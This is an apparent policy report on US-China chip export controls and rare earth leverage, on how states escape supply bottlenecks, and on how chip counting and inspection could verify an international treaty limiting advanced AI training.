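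Hardly any of these chips arrived, mainly because Chinese officials discouraged the purchases. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). That month China was reportedly preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought China wanted to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training AI while still working towards self-sufficiency.

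By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, the Financial Times reported. Its sources said each company was allowed 100,000, which is more than Stan's figure. According to the same report, summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep the chips outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers grow. The regulators told them they could ship to Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out that Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run most of the chips.

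In September, Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed chips, according to Stan. A few batches seem to have got through. The 20,000 chips known to have arrived are less than 3% of the 750,000 that Washington was apparently willing to license.

China's reluctance to import Nvidia chips hurts its AI developers, since Huawei makes a small fraction of what Nvidia does. But every Nvidia chip that a Chinese company installs is one it doesn't buy from Huawei, and the United States could block the sale of its replacement in a few years. Allowing small batches gives the best developers some help with training without taking much business from Chinese chipmakers. Limiting imports this way also gives the United States less to bargain with, because an H200 export licence is of little use if Chinese customs stops the chips.

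### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May, Xi visited Washington in September, and they met again in Shenzhen in November. The first two summits produced a Board of Trade and a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Neither summit changed the main export controls.

The truce was due to expire on November 10, a week after the US midterm elections. Shortly after Xi landed in Washington on September 23, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an extension to January 10, 2027. He said it would "give us more time" on economic matters, as Prokerala's *US, China extend trade truce to January 10 ahead of Trump-Xi meet* (2026) reports. MercoPress' *Trump and Xi end the state visit with the trade truce extended* (2026) reports that the summit brought no progress on rare earths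 or chip controls.

Both governments put the extension into law on November 9. A week later, with Trump about to leave for Asia, BIS released its rule on renting AI chips to Chinese companies in other countries. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" the next day.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump talked about Iran, the Strait of Hormuz and American farmers, and said the two countries would never have a problem while he and Xi were in charge. They didn't settle the dispute over chips. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said farm trade was a fairly easy way to show results and build trust, compared with AI and chip controls. Farm trade could also help Trump in farming states after his party's losses in the midterms.

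On November 24, eight days after the American rule came out, China extended its most important concession on chipmaking metals, announcing that it would keep its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony suspended for another two months. A Chinese government researcher told Global Times that this showed "continued goodwill and flexibility".

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which gives them one more chance to talk before the truce expires. American officials had been planning for such a meeting since the summer. According to sources in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026), the officials cut back the G20's agenda and saw the summit as a backdrop for the leaders' meeting.

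### What is paused, and until when

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Pause ends |
|---|---|---|
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths, battery technology and industrial diamonds | Paused | January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, and its stricter checks on graphite | Paused | January 27, 2027 |
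| China's ban on dual-use exports to 16 American companies and organisations | Paused, but exporters need a licence | About January 10, 2027 |
| China's retaliatory tariffs on American goods | 24 points paused, 10% in force | About January 10, 2027 |
| US Affiliates Rule | Paused | January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to the American military | In force | – |
| China's April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | In force | – |
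| US controls on AI chips, memory and chipmaking machines since 2022 | In force, with case-by-case review for the H200 | – |
| US rule of November 2026 on renting chips | In force | – |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) is short and gives no reason for choosing January 10. China's notice on rare earths was equally short.

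Several of China's pauses still leave exporters needing licences. The 16 American organisations can receive dual-use goods again, but the exporter must apply each time, and the ministry grants licences only to those that meet its requirements, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Gallium exporters also still need the ordinary licences China introduced in 2023. Chinese officials could therefore slow shipments to an American company without ending the truce.

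The two deadlines are 17 days apart. If talks fail on January 10, the rare earth controls return first, and China can use the gallium ban as a further threat until the second deadline. The gap dates from the original suspensions in 2025 and may result from separate paperwork more than from planning, but it is useful to China either way.

### Did minerals buy chip concessions?

American officials have given conflicting accounts of whether they traded chips for minerals. In April 2025 the United States stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In June, after rare earth shortages had begun to hurt American factories, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied that chips were being exchanged for rare earths. In July the administration told Nvidia it could sell the H20 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then told Reuters that the decision was part of the agreement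 on rare earth magnets, and Bessent also said the Americans had used the H20 in the negotiations.

So minerals probably helped China get the H20. The officials had some reason to exaggerate, since presenting the sale as a clever trade helped them defend it against critics who thought it endangered security. But their account fits the order of events and contradicts what Bessent had said a month earlier, so later denials deserve some caution.

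After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the US trade representative said chip export controls hadn't come up. That may well be true, but we can infer little from it about the H200 decision, which Trump had announced five months earlier. The two sides could also have kept chips off the agenda while knowing that a new restriction might endanger mineral supplies.

The timing of the H200 decision is consistent with a trade of chips for minerals. China agreed on October 30, 2025, to keep exporting minerals for a year, and Trump approved sales of the chip to China in December. The deal might have included a promise to approve those sales that wasn't on the White House's list.

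However, if China had given up some of its leverage over minerals to get the H200, we would expect it to accept the chips, or at least to ask for something it wanted more. Instead, it turned most of them away at customs. It could have valued the change in American policy as a precedent for better chips later. Still, the blocked shipments are the best evidence that China didn't trade mineral leverage for this concession.

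Nvidia had its own reasons to want the H200 sales, and it had good access to President Trump. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Trump's delegation to Beijing in May. The US government also had a financial motive, since it would receive a quarter of the revenue. These two motives can explain the H200 decision even if rare earths played no part in it.

U.S. officials also seem to have been divided. Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in November BIS released the rule that made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Loosening one control while tightening another can look like bargaining, but it may only reflect disagreement among officials.

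China kept the gallium ban from returning on November 28, despite the November chip rule. This is rough evidence that it was not using minerals to stop new chip restrictions. China might have been saving its threat for January, and the rule won't affect most existing rental contracts until February. The rule is also milder than a direct ban, since Chinese companies can still get compute under licence. Still, this was the first time since 2023 that China could easily have used minerals to retaliate against a major new American chip rule and chose not to.

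China seems to have used its leverage over minerals to win the suspension of the Affiliates Rule and probably the return of H20 sales. That leverage may also have made it easier for Trump to overrule officials who opposed selling China the H200, but lobbying and money explain that decision at least as well. There is no sign that it has led the United States to loosen the controls that matter most to China's chip industry, which cover high-bandwidth memory and the best chipmaking machines.

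### Why extend a truce for only two months?

A government that wants to keep using a control as a threat has good reason to suspend it briefly rather than repeal it. If China repealed its rare earth controls, it would have to write new ones to use them again, and everyone would see that as an attack. A suspended control returns automatically, so if nobody acts by January 10, Chinese exporters will need the extra licences again, and China can blame the Americans for failing to reach an agreement. The United States has the same advantage with its suspended Affiliates Rule.

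Short extensions also create more occasions to ask for something. A one-year truce gives each side one renewal to bargain over, while two-month extensions give it six. They also make an accidental breakdown more likely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that talks fail at any given deadline. Over a year, the chance of at least one failure is 5% with a single annual deadline but about 26% with six:

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

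Frequent meetings could lower the chance of failure at each deadline, because negotiators may catch problems sooner. Even so, a company that needs rare earths every week can't plan much beyond the next deadline.

Buyers also have less time to prepare. American companies' gallium stocks at the end of 2025 would have lasted about as long as one extension, but gallium is cheap to stockpile and buyers have had a year to do so. Short notice matters more for the strongest rare earth magnets, because manufacturers can take years to redesign products to work without them.

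Other motives at least partly explain the two months. The White House wanted a quiet autumn, and the September extension kept trade relations stable until well after the midterms (Desrochers, Kine and colleagues, 2026, *Trump's do-no-harm summit with Xi*). That was a reason to move the deadline past November, but it doesn't explain why the two sides extended it only to January.

China had a legal reason to wait. American courts had struck down the tariffs that Trump imposed under emergency powers, and his officials were talking about replacing them under Section 301. China's tariff commission said it would watch US actions and adjust its own tariffs accordingly. A one-year extension would have taken away much of China's ability to respond before it knew what the new tariffs were. The commission also said the two-month pause would give companies a "relatively stable, predictable" environment,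 which is hard to reconcile with so short a period.

Scott Kennedy of the think tank CSIS told Ganglani that the main issue in Shenzhen was what it would take to extend the truce beyond January. He thought the two sides might negotiate up to the January 10 deadline. They have little reason to settle early, because whoever agrees first gives up the chance that the other will become more worried as the deadline approaches.

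## How do states escape dependence on a bottleneck?

Each extension of the truce between the United States and China gives companies on both sides two more months to build up stocks and look for other suppliers. When a state uses a control, or even threatens to, buyers learn that they need an alternative, and once they have one, the next threat gives the state less leverage.

How long it takes a state to escape dependence varies with the input. In the first months, buyers can draw on their stocks, outbid other customers or buy through a third country, as American gallium users seem to have done. Approving another maker's product, or redesigning their own to need less of the material, can take a few months to several years. A new mine or refinery usually takes years. The supplier state's leverage is therefore greatest after buyers' stocks have run down and before new supply opens.

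Gholz and Hughes (2021) argue in *Market structure and economic sanctions* that estimates of a sanction's cost to its target are unreliable if they ignore how the market adjusts. Their example is China's restriction of rare earth exports in 2010.

### China's rare earth cut in 2010

On September 7, 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coastguard vessels near the disputed Senkaku islands, and Japan arrested the captain. China responded partly by stopping rare earth exports to Japan, according to the World Economic Forum's *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue* (2023). China then produced 97% of the world's rare earths. Shipments resumed after two months, according to Alabaster's *China restarts rare earth shipments to Japan* (2010).

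The French think tank Ifri was less sure at the time that there had been an embargo. China denied it. It had also cut its worldwide export quota by 40%, to just over 30,000 tonnes, so exporters may simply have been close to the limit.

The worldwide restrictions probably did more damage than the two-month stoppage. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) finds that rare earth prices rose 10- to 45-fold and stayed high for about five years. China relaxed the restrictions in 2015, after a World Trade Organization ruling.

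Japan's trade ministry put together a package worth just over $1 billion to make the country less dependent on China for rare earths, according to The New York Times' *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China*. In November 2010 the trading house Sojitz announced a partnership with the Australian miner Lynas. Sojitz hoped to buy more than 9,000 tonnes of rare earths a year for ten years, or over 30% of Japanese demand, according to AFP's *Japan, Australia move towards rare earths deal* (2010). Japan also stockpiled and recycled rare earths. Over the following years, its dependence on China fell from more than 90% to below 60%.

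A billion dollars seems cheap for that, since one 100-megawatt AI data center costs about four times as much. But Japanese manufacturers also had to pay the higher prices.

Those prices gave companies a reason to use less. Alfaro and colleagues searched patents worldwide for ways to use rare earths more efficiently or replace them, and found that such patents surged outside China after 2010. Toyota, Honda and Hitachi were among the companies that announced such work.

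Industries that relied heavily on rare earths then increased their exports faster than other industries in the same country, especially in Europe and Japan. Exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster in an industry one standard deviation more sensitive to rare earth supply than average. Rising demand for products such as electric cars is a less likely explanation, because it should also have helped the same industries in China, where Alfaro and colleagues found no similar growth.

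They also built a model of world trade in which China is the only supplier of rare earths. If technology stays the same, China gains a great deal from restricting exports and other countries lose heavily. If companies can invent ways to use less, China's gain is modest and the losses elsewhere almost disappear. Buyers can therefore escape much of the harm without anyone opening a new mine, although after 2010 they first went through several expensive years.

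### Japan's shortage in 2026

Japan depends on China for an average of less than 60% of its rare earths, but for a few of them it depends on China much more. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi made remarks about Taiwan in November 2025, and from January 2026 China tightened controls on exports of dual-use goods to Japan.

From January to September 2026, China exported 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide, which makers of chipmaking equipment need, to Japan, down from 887 tonnes in the same months of 2025, according to Sputnik's *中國1至9月稀土釔對日出口驟減98%* (2026). China's total yttrium oxide exports fell by only 26%, to 934 tonnes, so its exports to other countries must have more than doubled. Japan's imports of dysprosium, used in strong magnets, fell by 82% in the first half of the year, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026).

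*Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026) reported that by July, company filings showed mineral shortages starting to affect the wider Japanese economy. In October the Financial Times reported that Japan's yttrium stocks would last only a few months. The Japanese government denied that yttrium was about to run out. One large maker of electronic components said it was drawing on stock to keep production going.

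Japan still imported 204 tonnes of yttrium in the first half of 2026, although China recorded sending it only 18 tonnes in nine months. The two countries may count different products, and some cargoes may have left China before the controls tightened. But traders also have a strong reason to resell Chinese yttrium through other countries, because it costs $9 a kilogram in China and at least $1,150 elsewhere, according to Наумова (2026), in *FT*. At those prices, 887 tonnes would cost about $8 million in China but $1 billion elsewhere, as much as Japan's whole package after 2010.

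China has been selective about which minerals it withholds, as well as from which countries. According to Nurmamat (2026), in *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*, it had resumed gallium exports to Japan by June after a four-month suspension, probably for civilian uses. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* found that the stalled goods were mainly related to defence, which fits China's stated aim of preventing Japan's "remilitarisation".

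A control aimed at one country may weaken more slowly than the worldwide restrictions of 2010 did. Germany and South Korea received more yttrium oxide in 2026, so their governments have less reason to fund a new supplier. Private investors still have a reason to fund one because the price outside China is high.

### Japan's controls on South Korea in 2019

In July 2019, nine years after its own supplies stopped, Japan began requiring its companies to get a separate licence for each sale to South Korea of three chipmaking chemicals: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; fluorinated polyimide; and the photoresist used in EUV lithography. Japan said South Korea had mishandled sensitive goods. News media mostly saw the controls as retaliation for South Korean court rulings on forced labour during the Second World War.

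Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by 84% between June and July (The Japan Times, 2019). After a month there was no noticeable effect on production in either country, but South Korean companies were stockpiling and looking for other suppliers, according to The Japan News' *South Korean firms suddenly scrambling*.

In *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, Makioka and Zhang (2024) measured the effect on trade by comparing the controlled chemicals with similar products that the controls didn't cover.

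| What they measured | Change |
|---|---|
| Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea | Down 97% in the third quarter of 2019, and still low in 2021 |
| South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports from all countries | Little change |
| South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium | More than ten times as high by value |
| Sales of four South Korean chemical makers | Up 39% from 2016–18 to 2019–21 |
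| Sales of four Japanese chemical makers' South Korean subsidiaries | Up 56% over the same period |
| Sales of those subsidiaries' parent companies in Japan | Down about 15% from 2018 to 2021 |

South Korea replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride partly with imports from the United States and Taiwan. Its government also planned to spend 7.8 trillion won (roughly $6.5 billion) over seven years on making 100 strategic products at home. By September 2020 Samsung had started using South Korean hydrogen fluoride.

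Total photoresist exports from Japan hardly changed, because the controls covered less than 1% of them by quantity. For the controlled kind, Samsung reportedly turned to a joint venture in Belgium between the research center imec and the Japanese company JSR. JSR therefore kept part of the business, but the photoresist no longer needed a Japanese export license.

The trade figures are the most reliable part of this evidence. Makioka and Zhang call the sales figures suggestive because they cover only a few companies and demand for chips was growing anyway. They also found that South Korea's imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands almost stopped for one quarter, perhaps because the chemicals weren't available. A slump in the memory market seems at least as likely a cause, and a few expensive machines can change a quarter's total. The slump also makes it hard to tell whether the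 controls reduced South Korea's chip exports, which fell at the end of 2019.

South Korea found replacements much faster than Japan had in 2010, because companies in other countries already made the chemicals and only had to supply more. Japan had to help a new supplier grow.

### How close is China to making its own AI chips?

China is trying to escape a much harder bottleneck. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that its AI chip production was 1–4% of the American level in 2025 and will be 1–2% in 2026. The American figure presumably counts chips that American companies design, since Taiwan makes nearly all of them.

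Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Nvidia accounts for only about two-thirds of the compute from American designers, so 4% of its output would be roughly 2.6% of the American total. That is closer to the earlier, lower estimate than the 4% figure suggests. Epoch AI's estimate covers only Huawei, and other Chinese makers would add something to Chinese output. Both estimates also depend on how much foreign memory Chinese companies can still get, which is hard to know from outside.

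China's chip output can grow even as its share falls. If American output tripled in a year and China's share fell from 2.5% to 1.5%, the midpoints of the two Carnegie ranges, Chinese output would grow by 80%.

China has spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014 and added a package of up to $47.5 billion in 2024, many times what South Korea planned to spend on its chemicals. The money has helped less because China can't buy EUV machines from their only maker, and American rules restrict its access to high-bandwidth memory.

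The rare earth study suggests that Chinese developers will also learn to do more with fewer chips. That would reduce the harm from American controls even if Huawei never catches up with Nvidia.

### Paying for gallium and rare earths outside China

Rare earth producers outside China have made more progress in mining than in refining. China's share of mining has fallen from 97% in 2010 to about 60%, but Alfaro and colleagues put its share of processing at 90%. Thakare and Verma, in *How China's Rare Earth Export Restrictions Triggered Diversification*, say only that it is over 70%. Either way, a new mine does little to reduce a buyer's dependence if the ore still has to be refined in China.

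Lynas, which has a plant in Malaysia, is now the largest rare earth producer outside China. Caixin Global (2026) reported that in March 2026 the company agreed to reserve for Japan 75% of its heavy rare earth oxides, which include dysprosium. This should help Japan, but it leaves a quarter for all other buyers.

Gallium production is further behind but may be easier to expand, because idle plants outside China could supply far more than American companies use if someone paid to restart them.

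Investors hesitate to fund refineries because China can resume its exports at any time. A refinery that makes money when yttrium costs $1,150 a kilogram could go bankrupt if the price falls back towards $9. A government can reduce this risk with a price floor, which pays the producer the difference when the market price falls below an agreed level. It can also guarantee to buy a certain amount.

For gallium, either would be cheap. Suppose the US government guaranteed producers $1,000 a kilogram for the 19,000 kilograms that American companies use each year. The 2025 import price was about $600. If it fell to $300, the government would pay the $700 difference on each kilogram, or about $13 million a year. Producers could then plan beyond the next truce deadline. Too high a floor would waste public money, but in a market this small the waste would be minor compared with the cost of a shortage.

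Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that large buyers such as India, Japan and the United States could jointly offer purchase guarantees and insurance, and that South Korea could provide cheap finance and technical help. The alternative is to give China what it wants. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that relaxing American export controls in return for rare earths would encourage China to restrict rare earths again to win further concessions. This seems right if the United States stays dependent. A temporary concession could still make sense if it gave the United States the two or three years needed to open a refinery.

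### Pax Silica and a coalition of democracies

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to strengthen supply chains for AI, chips, minerals and energy among its partners. The other founding members were Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to ITIF (2026), a think tank in Washington. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which have two of the tightest bottlenecks, weren't among them.

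Membership in Pax Silica has grown quickly. Nine parties joined at a summit in Washington on June 25, 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the European Union was one of them. By August the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI.

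Signatories promise to coordinate and encourage investment, a much weaker commitment than agreeing to buy a certain amount of metal. At the June summit, Jacob Helberg of the State Department announced a "Pax Pass" for members that ship AI supplies through Panama, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the group a good first step but note that American officials have said little about how they will implement it.

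Japan's yttrium shortage was an early test of the value of membership. Japan is a founding member, but the Trump administration tried to help mainly by asking China to export more. Meanwhile, South Korea, another founder, was getting more yttrium oxide from China than before. Membership hasn't protected Singapore from American controls either, since the November rule on AI chips lists it as a diversion risk.

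Phillips-Robins and colleagues want their proposed coalition of democracies to go further than Pax Silica. Members could get easier access to American chips under a tiered system like the one Washington abandoned in 2025, but the allies would negotiate the terms. This access would give members a concrete reason to contribute, which Pax Silica's declaration does not. Members could also invest together in minerals.

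The plan also requires allies to trust that Washington will keep its commitments. Some allies are looking for other partners. France is planning a data center venture with the UAE worth more than $30 billion, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has called for middle powers to work together. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think such groups would be too small to compete with China or would tie democracies to unsuitable partners. That may be true of building AI infrastructure, but a few middle powers could easily pay for a gallium plant.

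### Could data center hosts act like OPEC?

OPEC is a group of oil-exporting states that try to raise prices by limiting production together. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country or bloc hosting a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure could gain similar power. They think even a single-digit percentage would be enough to "inflict real costs" if the host could credibly take it offline.

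A sudden shutdown would hurt customers with work running at the site, but its effect on world supply would be brief because supply is growing so fast. At the 3.3-fold yearly growth that Stanford HAI reports, losing 5% of the world's compute would set the total back by about 16 days, and losing 20% would set it back by about ten weeks.

A group of hosts with 20% of the world's compute would probably have to include several governments. Each would gain by staying open while the others shut down, since customers would pay more for the remaining compute. OPEC's members face the same temptation, but an oil state that pumps less can sell the oil later, while a host can't save unused computing time. Each idle month wastes about 2% of a chip's working life if operators replace chips every four years. A new 100-megawatt site would also lose nearly $200 million in revenue each month it sat idle.

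Most of that revenue belongs to the operator, which would have good reason to put its next chips in another country. An oil company can't move an oil field, but a cloud company can open a replacement data center elsewhere. This takes about two years in the fastest countries, and the company can move some of the work much sooner.

The comparison with OPEC fits states that supply chips and chipmaking machines better than it fits states that host data centers. Few states supply these products, and a new fab takes longer to build than a data center. Their products lose value too, but in a shortage they can sell what they withhold from one buyer to another.

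Hosts would probably do better to agree on common terms before they approve new sites than to threaten to switch off old ones. A host that withholds a permit gives up future income but leaves no chips idle. In the earlier example of two identical hosts competing for one data center, negotiating as one party would double their combined share. The agreement would have to include most of the countries that can offer power quickly, because otherwise a company could take its project to one that hadn't joined.

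## What part would host states play in an agreement to limit AI?

An agreement to limit AI would need the consent of nearly all the states that host data centers, though these states would struggle to coordinate as well as oil exporters do. Some researchers want governments to be able to slow or stop the development of the most powerful AI because they fear people could lose control of it. A government would probably join only if it could check that its rivals were complying. Software is easy to copy and hide, so most proposals rely on counting chips.

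### Why chips are easier to count than data centers

The largest AI data centers are hard to hide because they are huge and use as much power as a city, but smaller ones are much less conspicuous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centers worldwide already have more than ten megawatts. A government could put the chips in one of those without changing what is visible in satellite photographs.

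Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips from the factory onwards. Fewer than 20 factories make them, so monitors could record each new chip before it goes to one of the world's tens of thousands of data centers, where it would be harder to find.

### What inspectors would check

Scher and Thiergart consider how one government could check where another's AI chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and whether a model's test results are genuine.

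Inspectors could check the chips' locations by visiting declared sites, counting a sample of the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. This could start immediately. Chips could also report their own location by timing messages to servers around the world, but a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the location. A secure version is at least two years away.

Inspectors could detect training by asking the operator for a record of every job and repeating some of them in a data center that both governments trust. They would then check that the remaining chip time was too short for a banned training run. Another method is to let groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with other chips. The slow connection can carry text to users but not the data that chips exchange during large-scale training. This method wouldn't require inspectors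 to see any code, which might suit a host worried about spying.

The two governments could check test results by agreeing on a test program and running it in a protected part of the chip, where neither could see the other's secrets.

An agreement is easier to reach and verify if the chips are in fewer places, because fewer governments have to agree and inspectors have fewer buildings to watch. Scher and Thiergart point out that people elsewhere could still use the chips over the internet. But many governments want data centers of their own, and an agreement that is easy to verify would leave most of them without large ones.

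Scher and Thiergart admit that most of their methods need years of development. Inspectors would also need access to very sensitive sites, and the United States and China don't yet have a data center that both trust.

### The terms of one draft treaty

Scher's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, has published a full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It aims to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. The US government uses "super intelligence" more broadly, for AI in general. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely result of building such a system with present methods. Many experts think the danger is smaller. Scher and colleagues accept that governments aren't yet willing to sign.

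The draft measures training by the number of calculations it takes. Its main terms are:

- No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations (a trillion trillion). Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Within 120 days, each member must put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared site that inspectors can monitor.
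- Monitors follow new chips from the fab to the data center. Members can normally buy chips, but non-members can't.
- A member must open a suspected site within 24 hours if the United States and China both call for an inspection, up to 20 times a year.

The limit of 16 H100s is far lower than the threshold in the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies, which starts at about 760. The table shows why Scher and colleagues chose such a low number. It combines their views on detection with Scher and Thiergart's power figure. Like the draft, it assumes that training uses half of the chips' top speed.

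| H100s at one site | Power needed | Could other countries find it? | Time to reach the banned level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120 megawatts | Yes | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 12 megawatts | Probably | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.2 megawatts | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | 120 kilowatts | With difficulty | 4 months |
| 16 | 19 kilowatts | With great difficulty | 2 years |

A large site could break the limit in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to monitor it continuously. A site with 1,000 chips could break it in less than two weeks, and foreign intelligence agencies might never notice. The treaty would therefore depend on host governments to find and report the smaller sites on their own territory.

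### Who would have to agree

The United States and China had almost 90% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, so no agreement could work without them. Monitors would also need access to fabs, memory plants and packaging lines in Taiwan and South Korea, and to sales records for Dutch and Japanese machines.

Taiwan is a special problem because China would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

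The other hosts have only about a tenth of the compute, but if their share was the same in July 2026, together they had nearly five million H100-equivalents. At a limit of 16 H100s, every country with a modern supercomputer would count as a host.

Another proposal would start with middle powers, which have some economic weight but can't win an AI race. It would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of their AI services. As an outsider moved closer to superintelligence, the penalties would rise from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence. Each superpower might eventually join because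 membership would let it help isolate the other.

Middle powers control some of the tightest bottlenecks but would find it hard to use them against the United States, whose export rules can apply even to ASML's machines. The United States can also withhold AI models. According to Brookings, an American think tank, the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreigners from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Washington could also offer one member of the coalition a better deal to leave. The Netherlands and South Korea have mostly given way to American pressure when they faced it alone, so the coalition would have to ensure that any member that left would lose a great deal.

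### If one host refuses inspection

Suppose most countries have joined a treaty like MIRI's, and one host state refuses to let inspectors into a 100-megawatt data center run by an American company, saying they would be spies. The site has the equivalent of about 126,000 H100s.

Other governments could tell from a data center's heat whether it was running, but they would struggle to tell what it was being used for. Scher and Thiergart think a capable state could disguise training as ordinary use by running the chips more slowly. In their example, training would take only twice as long.

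When an American company runs a data center abroad, the United States could act fastest, by ordering the company to stop work or hand over its records. The host state could respond by using its legal powers to take over the building, though it might then struggle to run the machines. The United States couldn't give such an order to a local company, so "sovereign" data centers, which local companies run, would make a treaty harder to enforce.

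The members could also refuse to sell the host new chips, which would limit what it could do in the long term but wouldn't remove the immediate danger. MIRI expects a non-member's computing power to shrink as its chips break down and become obsolete. That would take years, and this site could complete a banned training run in little more than two hours.

MIRI's plan escalates from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling the hardware. An attack on another country's data center could start a war. A host's refusal doesn't prove wrongdoing, since the government might just be protecting military or commercial secrets. Other governments would probably want evidence of banned training before they used force.

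Before that, they could offer the host easier terms. The host could accept slow connections between groups of chips instead of showing inspectors its code, or switch the site off and let inspectors confirm that it stays off. MIRI would also offer members access to shared computing, and give poorer members technical help and money towards their costs.

The draft requires both the United States and China to consent to a special inspection. This is a weakness, because either could protect a friendly host state by refusing. The other could still use its own intelligence agencies, but it would have no legal right to enter the building.

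### What hosts would argue about

Governments would disagree about where data centers may be located. Under MIRI's draft, large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them. Countries that already have large sites would keep them, and other countries would find it harder to catch up. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests limiting small buyers' chip purchases and offering them cloud access instead. A government that wants its own data center to reduce its dependence on foreign companies would probably object.

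Inspection would be especially awkward for America's partners. The UAE promised Washington that it would cut its AI ties with China, but under the draft it would have to admit Chinese inspectors to its American-run campus. The inspectors could examine all the code and data for medium-sized training runs but couldn't take copies away. Inspectors from neutral countries might be easier to accept, but the United States and China would trust their findings less. There is some precedent for letting a rival in, since the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other to inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

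Compensation could be expensive. The draft lets companies keep running existing AI models, so many data centers would still earn money. But if inspectors couldn't rule out banned training, the operator would have to switch the chips off and lose its income from the site.

Scher and colleagues point out that the US Constitution requires the government to pay owners in the United States when it takes their private property. That wouldn't help a foreign government that had built power plants for a data center and then lost its main customer. Host states would be wise to settle who bears that loss before they sign.

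Export controls can help by limiting how many countries have large numbers of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that a country outside an agreement could otherwise become an unregulated "compute haven". The controls also give the United States something to offer China. Under MIRI's draft agreement, members could normally buy one another's chips, so the United States would have to lift most of its ban on selling AI chips to China.

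But controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which outsiders would find harder to monitor. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this risk, though they suggest stricter controls. For now the controls probably make an agreement easier to verify, since China makes so few AI chips. The controls could become an obstacle if Chinese production grew quickly before the two governments agreed on inspections.

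Chipmaking machines would cause a separate argument, because the draft requires American and Chinese consent for every transfer of them, even between members. China could therefore block the delivery of an ASML machine to TSMC in Taiwan or Arizona. The United States seems very unlikely to accept that without a large concession.

### Hidden sites and more efficient training

Critics can object that a limit based on counting chips will fail because some chips are already uncounted. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 could equip about 130 sites, each as powerful as 5,000 H100s. New methods also let distant sites train a model together. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state might split a training run among 20 sites of this size. If this cost 30% more than using one large site, a government could easily afford it.

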